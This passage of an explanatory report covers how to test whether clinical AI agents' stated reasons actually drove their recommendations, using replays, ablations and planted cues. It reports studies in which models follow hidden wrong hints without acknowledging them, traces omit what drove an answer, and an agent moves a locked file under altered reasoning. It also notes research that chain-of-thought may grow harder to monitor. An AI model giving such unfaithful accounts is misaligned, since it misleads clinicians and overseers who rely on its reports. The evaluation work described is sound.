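Liu and colleagues classified a hallucination as blocked if it appeared in the dialogue but the agent did not treat it as established fact when speaking to the patient. They classified all others as having an "impact on diagnosis". Their method could not support that causal label, because they did not remove the invented statements and rerun the consultations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between consultations with and without such hallucinations. The researchers suggest that the inventions may have prompted the agent to gather more information, which is possible, but many of them may have had no effect on the diagnosis.

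A log showing that the agent fetched the creatinine doesn't show that the agent used it, since an agent that copied the old order could have fetched it too. Logs are much better for ruling causes out. If the laboratory result arrived after the agent had settled on the dose, or the query failed and no other document gave the value, the measurement cannot have influenced the recommendation, even if the trace cites it.

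### Replaying the apixaban run

An evaluator can replay a run to test whether a recorded input or tool result mattered. The software restores the run to a chosen step, changes that value, and lets the agent continue. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies this to search agents by deleting one retrieved document and reusing the logged steps before it, so the original and replayed runs are identical up to the deletion.

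For apixaban, the evaluator first replays the run from the laboratory query and returns a creatinine of 1.2 instead of 1.6. The patient is still 82 and weighs 58 kg, which meets two of the label's criteria, so the dose should stay at 2.5 mg. The evaluator then also changes the weight to 70 kg. This replay has to start earlier, at the chart, because the agent read the weight before it queried the laboratory. The patient now meets only the age criterion, so the dose should become 5 mg. A third replay keeps the weight at 70 kg but returns the creatinine to 1.6.

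| Creatinine and weight in the replay | Dose under the label | If the agent gives that dose | If the agent gives the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 mg/dL, 58 kg | 2.5 mg | It may be applying the rule, or ignoring creatinine altogether | Creatinine affects the dose, but not as the label says |
| 1.2 mg/dL, 70 kg | 5 mg | At least one of the two values affects the dose | It may be using age alone, the old order, or a weight from elsewhere in the chart |
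| 1.6 mg/dL, 70 kg | 2.5 mg | With 5 mg in the row above, creatinine matters at this weight | The change in weight is enough to raise the dose, whatever the creatinine |

An unchanged dose in the first replay is correct but gives almost no evidence of what caused it. Agents that copy the old order or consider only age fail the second replay. An agent that gives the lower dose to anyone under 60 kg would pass both and fail only the third. If the doses are 2.5, 5 and 2.5 mg, then creatinine and weight each affect the dose when the other does not meet its criterion. Testing the effect of age would require separate replays.

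The evaluator should also read the new traces. If the agent receives 1.2 and still writes that the creatinine is above 1.5, at least one stated premise did not come from the laboratory result. If the agent correctly writes 1.2, that is reassuring but does not prove that the value affected the dose, so the evaluator needs further ablations to test the stated reasons.

New results enter a hospital record every hour, so the replay must use a frozen copy of the record as it stood during the run. It must also be unable to place real orders. Any altered value must be consistent throughout the record. If the weight is changed but a nursing note still gives it as 58 kg, an agent that keeps the dose at 2.5 mg may have relied on the note. The log will show whether the agent opened it.

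Changing one step can also change the steps that follow. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) tested web-browsing agents by removing the action an agent had chosen at its first step and letting it continue. At each of the next three steps, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 22% to 28% of pairs. An agent given a lower creatinine value might likewise run a different search and read a different passage. Evaluators can then compare the final doses, but they can't compare the two runs line by line. A change in dose reflects everything that followed from the new value, including any new searches.

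### Why one replay is not enough

A replay can end differently even when nobody has changed anything, so a change in the agent's behavior after a document is deleted may not be due to the deletion. *Bridge Evidence* attributes any such change only to the deleted document.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how often a failed run succeeds when it is replayed without any change. They used agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock records for a simulated online retailer, and selected 62 runs that failed persistently. Their software restored each run to a randomly chosen step, repeated the agent's original action and let the agent continue. 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. An evaluator who had changed something at that step and replayed the run once could easily have credited the change with the success.

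Their remedy is a control called a paired placebo. For each proposed correction, they run five continuations with the new action and five with the original action from the same step, then subtract the original action's success rate from the new one's. In one late-delivery case, correcting an email to the customer led to success in all five continuations, against one of five for the placebo, an effect of 80 percentage points. One model instead proposed changing a refund, which lowered the success rate from three of five with the placebo to zero of five.

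The apixaban replays need the same control, with the creatinine left at 1.6. Suppose the agent gives 5 mg in four of five altered replays and one of five unaltered ones. This is weak evidence that the alteration changed the dose. If it had no effect and five of the ten answers were 5 mg anyway, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 21% of the time, while a split of five to none would arise less than 1% of the time. A few replays can also miss rare errors. An agent that gives the wrong dose in 5% of runs has a 77% chance of making no dosing errors in five replays.

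Canale and Soulis could check their restorations exactly because their simulated retailer always responds the same way to the same action. Before changing anything, their software confirmed that every earlier tool result matched the recording byte for byte. A hospital that replays a run on a rented model may also find that the supplier has withdrawn the version used in the patient's care, in which case the replay tests the successor instead.

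### Finding the step that went wrong

Developers can't replay every step of thousands of failed runs, so they need a way to decide where to look. In *From Features to Actions* (2026), Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues compared two approaches, feature attribution and diagnosis from the log.

The researchers first tested attribution on the kind of task it was designed for, in this case classifying job advertisements as IT or non-IT. They used two standard methods, SHAP and LIME, to score each word's influence on the classification. They then altered the inputs slightly and measured how similar the word rankings remained, using a rank correlation in which 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.86 for a simple logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network. Stable scores are not necessarily faithful, but scores that change with trivial edits would be hard to use.

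The agent experiments used 50 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark TAU-bench, run with OpenAI's o4-mini, and 33 web-research tasks from AssistantBench, run with GPT-4.1. GPT-5 then checked the log of each run for violations of six rules, without being told whether the run had succeeded. The rules included choosing a suitable tool, keeping to the plan and maintaining a consistent picture of the situation.

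On the airline tasks, the last rule, state tracking consistency, stood out. The judge found it violated in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with a violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one. The abstract reports this difference as a relative fall of 49%. An apixaban agent would make this kind of error if it read a new weight of 70 kg but kept calculating with 58 kg. On the web tasks, the main sign of failure was choosing the wrong tool, which the judge found in 48.4% of failed runs and no successful ones, though only two runs succeeded.

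To combine the two approaches, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict success on the airline tasks from the six marks, then applied SHAP to it. Alignment with the user's intent ranked highest, followed by state tracking and correct use of tools. Readers can tell from the scores which violations are associated with failure across many runs, but not what went wrong in a particular run. The researchers therefore conclude that log-based diagnosis can reliably explain agents' failures and attribution cannot.

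The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment supports it less than the paper suggests. A fair comparison would have applied attribution to the agent's own inputs at a particular step. The experiment applied SHAP only to the judge's six marks, so SHAP could hardly have located an error more precisely than those marks did. The researchers also did not check the judge's diagnoses against known causes of failure, and they acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational. The numbers are small and not entirely consistent. The airline percentages imply that 16 runs had a state-tracking violation and that 10 of those failed. They also fit 31 successes and 19 failures, although the paper reports 28 and 22.

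The most useful part for a buyer is the Minimal Explanation Packet described by Chaduvula and colleagues. It combines the explanation with the evidence behind it, such as tool results and retrieved documents, and with signs of whether it is reliable, such as rule violations and replay results. For the apixaban dose, the packet would contain the trace, the laboratory entry, the label text and the three replay results. A hospital's safety team needs all of this, though clinicians don't need all of it at the bedside.

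A judge's finding that step 12 went wrong is only an account of the failure until someone tests it by correcting the step and replaying the run. Canale and Soulis ran such tests with 13 recent models, each of which read the failed runs and proposed one corrected action per run. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about which step was decisive, on 87% of runs, but came eighth at repairing them, though the differences between models were not statistically significant. Agreement about where a run failed is therefore a poor substitute for a replay. Even a successful repair may not correct the original cause. If the agent misread the weight at step 3, correcting the order at step 12 would fix the dose but not the misreading, which could recur with the next patient.

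### When several agents agree

Some clinical systems give a case to several agents, with roles such as cardiologist and pharmacist, and combine their opinions. If three agents all recommend 2.5 mg, their agreement is stronger evidence when each has read the chart separately. If each misread the chart in 5% of cases, independently of the others, all three would misread it in about one case in 8,000. If they all relied on one agent's reading, all three would be working from a misread chart in one case in 20.

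Agents often share sources by design. In Aegle, the system described in *Beyond the Individual* (2026), specialist agents reason independently from the same frozen patient record. This may stop them from settling too early on one another's ideas, but it doesn't protect them from a mistake in the record. Versions of *MeDxAgent* (2026) give every later agent a summary instead of the full conversation with the patient, so if the summary omits a drug, none of those agents see it. Agents that run on the same model can also share its mistakes, such as a wrong threshold learned in training, even when each reads the chart for itself.

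Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six multi-agent systems on 14,400 medical test cases, using an LLM to label failures at set points in the discussions. In 98.42% of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of going back to the evidence. A case counts toward that figure even if this happened only once, and an agent that was right the first time should repeat its view, but the repetition adds no new evidence. More worryingly, in 28.76% of cases the step that combined the opinions relied on an agent's title instead of checking the evidence, and in 5.11% a wrong majority overrode a correct minority.

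In one case, an agent looking at a pathology image chose the correct answer but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents adopted the false description, and all of them eventually agreed on a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues found that many important errors arise when one agent's claim passes into another's input and its origin becomes harder to see. In another case, three agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging cancer, and the final summary described the conflict as a difference in terminology.

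The labelling model tended to over-report failures. Compared with the majority view of three medical experts on 400 examples, it missed very few but raised 48 false alarms. The audit was also observational, so it can't establish what would have happened if an agent had gone back to the image.

A run log helps here if it records where each claim first appeared and which agents opened the original source. For the apixaban dose, an evaluator can count how many of the three agents queried the laboratory system and how many only received "creatinine 1.6" in a message. The evaluator can also replay the run with a false value of 1.2 in the shared summary, while the laboratory system still returns 1.6, to identify agents that never notice the discrepancy and so provide no check.

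Dividing work among agents can still improve accuracy. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave batches of retrieval, extraction and dosing tasks either to a single agent or to a coordinator that assigned each task to a separate agent. With 80 tasks, the single agent's accuracy fell to 16.6%, while the multi-agent system's accuracy was 65.3%. The separate agents did different tasks, so nobody had to treat agreement between them as evidence.

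### Summaries of the run

Few clinicians will read the full log of a multi-agent run before signing an order. In the research symposium poster *EXAIM*, Woldesenbet and Behrens (2026) propose software that sits between the agents and the clinician and summarizes the agents' reasoning as they produce it. The summaries are meant to let clinicians follow a diagnosis as it develops without being overwhelmed by text. Woldesenbet and Behrens describe a design but do not report testing whether the summaries match the agents' reasoning.

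Such a summary can be unfaithful because it does not match the traces, because the traces do not reflect what produced the recommendation, or both. Suppose an agent writes in its trace that the only creatinine result it could find was 11 months old and that it would use 1.6 for now. If the summary reads "Reduced kidney function confirmed," the doctor does not learn that the result is old, which should have made her order a new test.

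The first kind of error is easy to check because the log contains both the summary and the entries it condenses. Each sentence of the summary can link to its entries, so readers can verify what the summary includes. To find what it left out, someone has to compare a sample of full runs with their summaries, looking especially for old values, failed queries and disagreements between agents.

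## Testing whether the stated reasons affected the recommendation

An evaluator can use the run log to confirm the apixaban patient's age, weight and creatinine, the agent's three reasons for recommending 2.5 mg. To test whether those reasons affected the dose, the evaluator has to remove them and see whether the agent still recommends it. Two research teams did this in 2026 with language models that answered medical exam questions, and both found that most of the cited findings could be removed without changing the answer. However, an agent that applied the apixaban label perfectly could do even worse on the same test.

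### The ablation score

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the complete case, and record its answer and the reasons it cites.
2. Find the text or data in the case that each reason refers to.
3. Remove the material behind one reason and leave everything else alone.
4. Run the model again and note whether the answer changes.
5. Restore the material and repeat with the next reason.

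The ablation score is the fraction of cited reasons whose removal changes the answer. If an agent cites five findings and the recommended dose changes only when the creatinine is removed, the score is 1/5. Researchers usually average the scores over many cases.

The score measures the share of stated reasons that affected the recommendation, so an explanation can score high and still be incomplete. An agent that cites one finding scores 1 if its recommendation depended on that finding, even if it also relied on an old order that it never mentioned. An agent that lists the patient's sex and blood pressure alongside its real reasons gets a lower score, which is fair if those items had no effect.

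### Editing the trace and editing the case

An evaluator can also edit the reasoning trace instead of the case, an approach that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected a large model's traces on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and altered them in four ways. Cutting a trace short, or inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there, tests whether the answer depends on the trace at all. Rewording the trace tests whether the answer depends on particular phrasing. Replacing the trace with rows of dots tests whether the model benefits merely from having more text to compute over.

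The dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording made little difference. The effect of cutting the trace short varied greatly between subjects. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model already answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly without a trace, so it rarely needed one. Researchers still use these tests, sometimes in revised form. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with a single set of three dots.

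Editing the trace shows whether the dose depends on what the model wrote. Editing the case shows whether it depends on the patient's findings, and the two tests can give different results. An agent might work out the dose directly from the chart and then write an accurate account of how it did so. Introducing an error into that account would leave the dose at 2.5 mg, but changing the chart would change it. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful. An agent might instead invent a weight in its trace and calculate the dose from that. The dose would then depend on the trace, and correcting the chart would not change it.

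*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports something close to the second pattern in agents that manage files, some of them locked. When the agents used their own reasoning, they never moved a locked file. The researchers then gave them reasoning written for a history in which the same file was unlocked. An agent running on Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs of histories, and one running on Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104. When the reasoning was held fixed, changing the history changed the agent's action in at most two pairs. A clinical agent that behaved this way would sometimes act on a false creatinine value in its reasoning, even when its input contained the correct one.

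In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) found much less dependence on the trace. He reversed the first reasoning step of an agent built on GPT-4o and let it continue. The final answer stayed nearly the same for 96% of science questions, but for only 20% of mathematics questions. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming, but still gave its original answer.

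Khanzadeh concludes that such traces are theater. But the agent wrote new steps after the false premise, and he reports that it often noticed the contradiction and corrected it. An answer that follows from an openly corrected trace is not evidence of unfaithfulness, so an evaluator has to read the new trace before scoring the result. Khanzadeh also draws his main conclusion from only 30 audited traces, although he describes a set of 500 questions.

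For a clinician, editing the case is usually more important, because she wants to know whether the dose depends on her patient.

### Removing findings from exam questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with "REDACTED" and asked again. This changes the question rather than the model's stated reasoning, although the paper describes it as removing reasoning steps. About 10% of the removals changed the answer.

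Afolabi and colleagues also separated harmful changes from helpful ones. For questions a model first got right, the damage rate is the average share of removals that made the answer wrong. For questions it first got wrong, the rescue rate is the average share of removals that made the answer right. Net flip is damage minus rescue. If a model needed the findings it cited, removing them should mostly do harm, so they treat a negative net flip as likely evidence of unfaithfulness, but not proof.

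| Model | Questions first answered wrongly | Removals that changed the answer | Damage | Rescue | Reported net flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.31 | −0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14 | 12% | 0.11 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 11% | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.16 |

All three net flips are negative, but each rescue rate is based on only the 8 to 14 questions that the model first got wrong. GPT-5's rescue rate of 0.31 amounts to about two and a half of 8 questions, while its damage rate of 0.05 amounts to about four and a half of 92. Removing findings lowered accuracy in all three models, from 0.92 to 0.90 for GPT-5, from 0.86 to 0.78 for Claude and from 0.89 to 0.84 for Gemini. The paper's claim that removals helped more often than they harmed is therefore true of the rates but not of the number of answers. Only GPT-5's net flip has a 95% interval that excludes zero,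 and the net flips reported for GPT-5 and Gemini don't quite match the difference between their damage and rescue rates.

The redactions also removed less information than they appear to. In the paper's example, a six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and the model correctly cites the infections as a sign of immune deficiency. The researchers redact "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says that he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections. An unchanged answer therefore wouldn't show that the model had ignored the infections.

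*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) describes a similar test of six models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed each concept's explicit mention from the question and asked again. They report that only 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary to the answer, although the scores in their tables average about 25%. The necessity score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. The paper calls this the "correctness paradox" and suggests that models often reach the right answer by a shortcut and then give plausible clinical reasons for it.

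Their worked example shows a problem with the method. The vignette describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, whose mother took lithium. GPT-4o-mini cites five concepts, including "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", but the vignette as quoted mentions neither. The model inferred DiGeorge syndrome as the diagnosis, and hypoparathyroidism is essentially its answer, low parathyroid hormone. It is unclear what the researchers could have removed from the vignette to test these two concepts, but they count both as causal, which gives a score of 3/5. Counting only the three concepts that describe the newborn or the mother lowers the score to 1/3.

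Bolla and colleagues also compared the models with one another. On average, two models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts that either one cited. They conclude that models can agree on an answer while reasoning quite differently. That may be true, but in the same paper, each model's cited concepts overlapped by about 3% to 13% when it answered the same question repeatedly. Two different models therefore overlap about as much as one model does with itself. Much of the apparent disagreement could come from wording, since a method that compares exact labels would treat "raised creatinine" and "renal impairment" as different reasons.

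### Answers that would have changed anyway

As with a replay, an answer that changes after a removal might have changed anyway. Neither team reports rerunning the unaltered question in its ablation test to measure this. Afolabi and colleagues used the models' default settings, which usually leave some randomness in the output.

In a separate experiment, Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times and reported the share of runs that gave the same answer. For OpenBioLLM, a small biomedical model, this was 73%. If the figure refers to the most common answer, a second run would match the first at most 73% of the time, whatever the first answer was. Simply rerunning the model would therefore change the answer at least 27% of the time, compared with 28% when a cited concept was removed.

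The table gives the result of this subtraction for all six models. It also gives the share of answers that changed when Bolla and colleagues paraphrased the question without changing its clinical content, again calculated by subtraction from their stability figures.

| Model | Changed after removing a cited concept | Minimum change on a plain rerun (calculated) | Changed after paraphrasing (calculated) |
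|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| MedGemma | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.51 |

The evidence is much stronger for MedGemma, a Google model trained on medical text, than for OpenBioLLM. Two MedGemma runs can differ only if at least one departs from the most common answer, so the chance of a change on a plain rerun is at most twice the minimum, or 8%. Removing a concept changed its answer 23% of the time, which is more than chance variation of that size would explain. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini also scored above their upper limits for chance variation. For OpenBioLLM, GLM and MiniMax, chance variation could account for most or all of the score. OpenBioLLM and DeepSeek-R1 have similar scores, 0.28 and 0.33, but only DeepSeek-R1's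 is good evidence that the concepts it cited affected its answers.

This comparison assumes that both experiments used the same temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Bolla and colleagues give a temperature of 0.7 for the ten reruns but none for the ablations. If they ran the ablations at zero, random sampling would explain few of the changes. But a model that gives two diagnoses nearly equal probability can still switch after a trivial edit, and the last column suggests that this happened often. For three of the six models, paraphrasing the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept did. Paraphrasing is a useful but imperfect control, because it changes more words than a removal does and may accidentally change the content.

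Unstable answers could also produce the correctness paradox. When models are uncertain about a question, they tend to get it wrong more often and to change their answers more often. Suppose that removing a concept has no effect, and that rerunning the same prompt changes 40% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The ablation scores would then be 0.40 and 0.20, close to the reported 0.398 and 0.212, even though none of the cited reasons affected the answers.

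Bolla and colleagues found that ablation scores fell as answers became more consistent, with a rank correlation of −0.466. They interpret this as a warning that a consistent model may be relying on a stable shortcut, but noise would produce the same correlation. They don't report consistency separately for right and wrong answers, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is correct. Subtracting each question's rerun rate from its ablation score would largely settle this.

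*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) had already raised a similar objection, finding that weak models' preference for particular answer choices distorted one of Lanham and colleagues' measures. After a correction for that preference, measured unfaithfulness rose almost in step with accuracy. The paper warns against treating the rate at which answers change as a measure of faithfulness. The paradox also gets little support from a different kind of measure in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which counts an answer as less faithful when it depends on steps outside those that should support it. Unfaithfulness on this measure had no consistent relationship with correctness, but it was higher when the model was less certain of its answer, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80.

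### Reasons that can stand in for one another

Even without noise, an ablation score can be low for an agent that used every reason it cited. The apixaban patient meets three criteria and only two are required, so removing any one of them should not change the dose.

The table shows how the label-following, age-only and order-copying agents would score if each cited all three criteria. The evaluator removes a criterion by substituting a value that does not meet it, such as a creatinine of 1.0.

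| How the agent chooses the dose | Single removals that change it | Paired removals that change it |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the label | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Looks only at age | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Copies the old order | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The agent that follows the label scores zero on single removals, the same as the agent that copies the order and worse than the agent that ignores two of its three stated reasons. Paired removals rank the three agents correctly. Bao and colleagues' pancreatitis test avoided this problem by withholding lipase and amylase together, since either result alone might have been enough for the diagnosis.

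This kind of redundancy is common in exam questions, which often contain several clues to one diagnosis. It may also explain the correctness paradox, because an easy question may have more clues than a model needs. Both teams acknowledge the limits of removing one item at a time. Afolabi and colleagues call their result a lower bound on causal influence because removing single steps cannot capture interactions, and Bolla and colleagues recommend removing several concepts at once.

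Testing every pair of reasons takes three tests for three reasons but ten for five, and if any one of three clues is enough for a diagnosis, removing two won't change it. A first check that needs fewer tests is to remove all the cited reasons together. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does this for clinical trial matching, where a model decides whether a patient is eligible. A patient can fail several criteria at once, so fixing one would not make her eligible. The researchers edited each rejected patient's record so that none of the reasons given for rejection still applied, then asked the model again. Across six combinations of matching method and model, the decision changed to eligible in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases.

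A clinician audited a sample of the edits and judged about 80% of them valid. Even if none of the invalid edits changed a decision, the best matcher would have changed its decision for only about 81% of the valid ones. An unchanged rejection may mean that the stated reasons had no effect, or that an unstated reason was enough to exclude the patient. In either case, a patient who resolved every stated reason could be rejected again.

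The combined test has a limitation too, because it cannot show which reasons mattered. The age-only agent would pass it, since removing all three criteria also removes the age. An evaluator who wants to tell the reasons apart still needs to test smaller combinations. Shapley values measure a finding's contribution by averaging its effect over many such combinations.

### What happens when the model is an agent

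Afolabi et al. and Bolla et al. both gave the model the whole case in a single text and asked it to choose from a list, whereas an agent has to find the facts and usually answers in free text. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the test by Afolabi et al. the closest existing one in medicine, and says the field still lacks a version for free-text reasoning that follows a patient over time. Several recent studies of agents supply parts of such a test.

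In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) introduced six kinds of failure into what clinical agents received from their tools and compared the results with runs in which the tools worked. When a fault was added to tasks that an agent could otherwise complete, the agent failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of evaluations, depending on the model and its configuration. The comparison with fault-free runs makes the design sounder than that of the exam studies in one respect. But Zhan and colleagues scored whether the agent completed the task safely, not whether its explanation named the tool result the outcome depended on.

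An agent may also act without the evidence its explanation would need. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 656 test cases, 98 of them in healthcare operations, to check whether agents establish the required facts before they change anything. In controlled tests, agents sometimes retrieved relevant information and then acted even though the decisive evidence was missing. An apixaban agent would be making a similar mistake if it recommended 2.5 mg after its creatinine query had failed.

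*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside medicine, had agents investigate simulated organisms, each with a hidden genetic fault, then name the fault and choose an intervention to restore normal function. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but identified the fault in only 55%. Where several faults could explain the initial findings and an experiment could tell them apart, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but named the correct fault in only 30% of those sessions.

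To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models the complete records of real sessions, cut off just before the diagnosis. When the records included the result each possible fault would produce in every experiment, the models picked the right fault in 88% to 100% of cases. When the models had to work out these predictions themselves, this fell to between 51% and 74%. An agent can therefore have the decisive result in its log, and could cite it accurately, without using it correctly to reach its conclusion.

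An evaluator can also cut a clinical agent's run just before the recommendation, change the creatinine value in the finished record, and ask only for the dose. The agent cannot then run a different search, so any difference in the dose is easier to interpret. To see how the creatinine value affects the search, the evaluator still has to replay the run from the laboratory query.

Tests of agents need a baseline at least as much as tests of exam models do. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tested language models on multi-step diagnosis and inserted text that carried no new diagnostic information. The outcome changed in 8.3% to 31.7% of cases, roughly the same range as the ablation scores in the exam studies, even though no clinical finding had been removed.

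None of these studies alters the findings that a clinical agent cites for its recommendation in its run and compares the result with an unaltered rerun. Buyers will probably have to ask the vendor for that test or run it themselves.

### A test for the apixaban agent

An evaluator could test the agent with nine versions of each patient's record.

| Version of the record | Number of versions | Dose under the label |
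|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1 | 2.5 mg |
| A note reworded, with no finding changed | 1 | 2.5 mg |
| One criterion replaced by a value that does not meet it | 3 | 2.5 mg |
| Two criteria replaced | 3 | 5 mg |
| All three replaced | 1 | 5 mg |

Reruns of the unaltered record provide the baseline, and the reworded note shows how easily the agent reacts to a change that should not matter. Running each version five times means 45 runs per patient. MIRA-v2 took about a minute and a half per case, so 45 runs would take a little over an hour of computing.

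Replacing values is better than deleting them. An agent with no creatinine result should request one, and an evaluator who counted that request as a changed answer would mistake good sense for evidence about how the agent chose the dose. Real charts also don't contain visible redactions, and Afolabi and colleagues admit that they cannot entirely rule out an effect of the mask itself. A creatinine of 1.0 is an ordinary result that the agent has to deal with as it would in any chart. Some findings are harder to replace. For "cleft palate", a clinician would have to write a normal examination that fits the rest of the case.

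The evaluator should include some patients who meet exactly two criteria. Replacing either criterion should then raise the dose to 5 mg, so single replacements are informative and an agent that follows the label scores 1 instead of 0. Patients who meet only one criterion can reveal the opposite error, since the agent should start at 5 mg and move to 2.5 mg when a second criterion is added.

The result for each version is how often the dose changed, minus how often it changed when the unedited case was rerun. The direction of the change also matters, because an agent that responds to a lower creatinine by recommending 10 mg has used the value, but not as the label does. When no rule determines the right answer, as with a ranked list of causes for a headache, a clinician has to decide in advance what would count as a change.

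The number of patients needed depends on the size of the effect. If plain reruns change the dose 5% of the time and a replacement changes it 20% of the time, the evaluator needs roughly 75 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 patients and one run of each version, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 24. More runs per patient reduce the noise but don't substitute for more patients, so the interval should be based on the number of patients, not the total number of runs.

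A good result on this test would show that the stated criteria affect the dose in patients like those tested, but it would not rule out other influences. The models that Afolabi and colleagues tested also tended to follow planted hints about the answer, mostly without mentioning them. Removing the findings that the models did mention would not have revealed the influence of those hints.

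## Testing for influences the explanation leaves out

An explanation can list only reasons the agent used and still omit the one that determined the answer. Suppose the apixaban patient's chart contains an old note listing 5 mg twice daily. The agent recommends 5 mg and explains that the patient has atrial fibrillation and needs protection against stroke. That is true, and the explanation would pass an ablation test because the recommendation would change if the patient had no atrial fibrillation. But without the note the agent would have recommended 2.5 mg, and the doctor cannot learn this from the explanation.

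### Planting a cue

To expose an omission like this, the evaluator has to guess what the hidden influence might be and plant it as a cue:

1. Run the model on the case without the cue and record the answer.
2. Add a cue that favors a different answer, leave everything else alone, and run the model again.
3. Select the cases in which the answer moved to the one the cue favors.
4. Count how many explanations in those cases say that the cue influenced the answer.

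The share in the last step is the acknowledgement rate. It has to exclude cases where the answer stayed the same, because in those cases the model has no influence to acknowledge. Afolabi and colleagues, who ran one of the ablation tests on exam questions, also tried adding a line that gave the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.1 had already answered 89 of the 100 questions correctly without this hint, so the hint changed only 11 answers. None of Claude's 100 explanations mentioned the hint, but only those 11 failed to acknowledge an influence.

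Counting every case can also make a model's explanations look better than they are. An explanation that mentions an old note only to reject it is good, but it isn't evidence that the model would mention an old note it had followed.

### What general-purpose models acknowledge

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a language model's reasoning trace can omit what shifted its answer. They added text that favored a particular option. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that the answers moved towards that option while the traces did not mention the added text. In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before answering, and found that these traces also often left out such hints.

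Reasoning models produce a trace (or "thinking") and then an answer, and the two can differ sharply. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models general-knowledge and science questions with misleading hints, and examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint. In more than half of these cases the answer did not acknowledge the hint, and in 11.8% neither the answer nor the trace did. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an extreme example, GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its answers. A vendor who reports an acknowledgement rate should therefore specify which text it covers and whether clinicians will see that text.

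Traces may also become less useful for this purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

### Wrong hints in medical questions

In their more revealing experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added an incorrect hint, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", to each of the 100 questions and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning with the answer.

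| Model | Correct without a hint | Followed the wrong hint | Correct with the wrong hint | Explanations mentioning the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 80% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 85% | 13% | 0% |

These effects are far too large to be chance variation between runs. The last column counts all 100 explanations, not only those for changed answers, but this makes little difference for Claude, which acknowledged the hint in 41 of the 80 answers that followed it, also 51%. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it, so acknowledgement didn't make the answers safer, though it did give readers a reason to distrust them.

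The zeros for GPT-5 and Gemini may understate how often these models mentioned the hint. Afolabi and colleagues used a program to search the explanations for phrases containing the word "hint". It would have missed "the question gives B as correct", and they call their rates lower bounds. They also searched only the short explanation that each model returned. GPT-5 may have discussed the hint in reasoning that its users can't see, as GPT-OSS-120B did in its traces.

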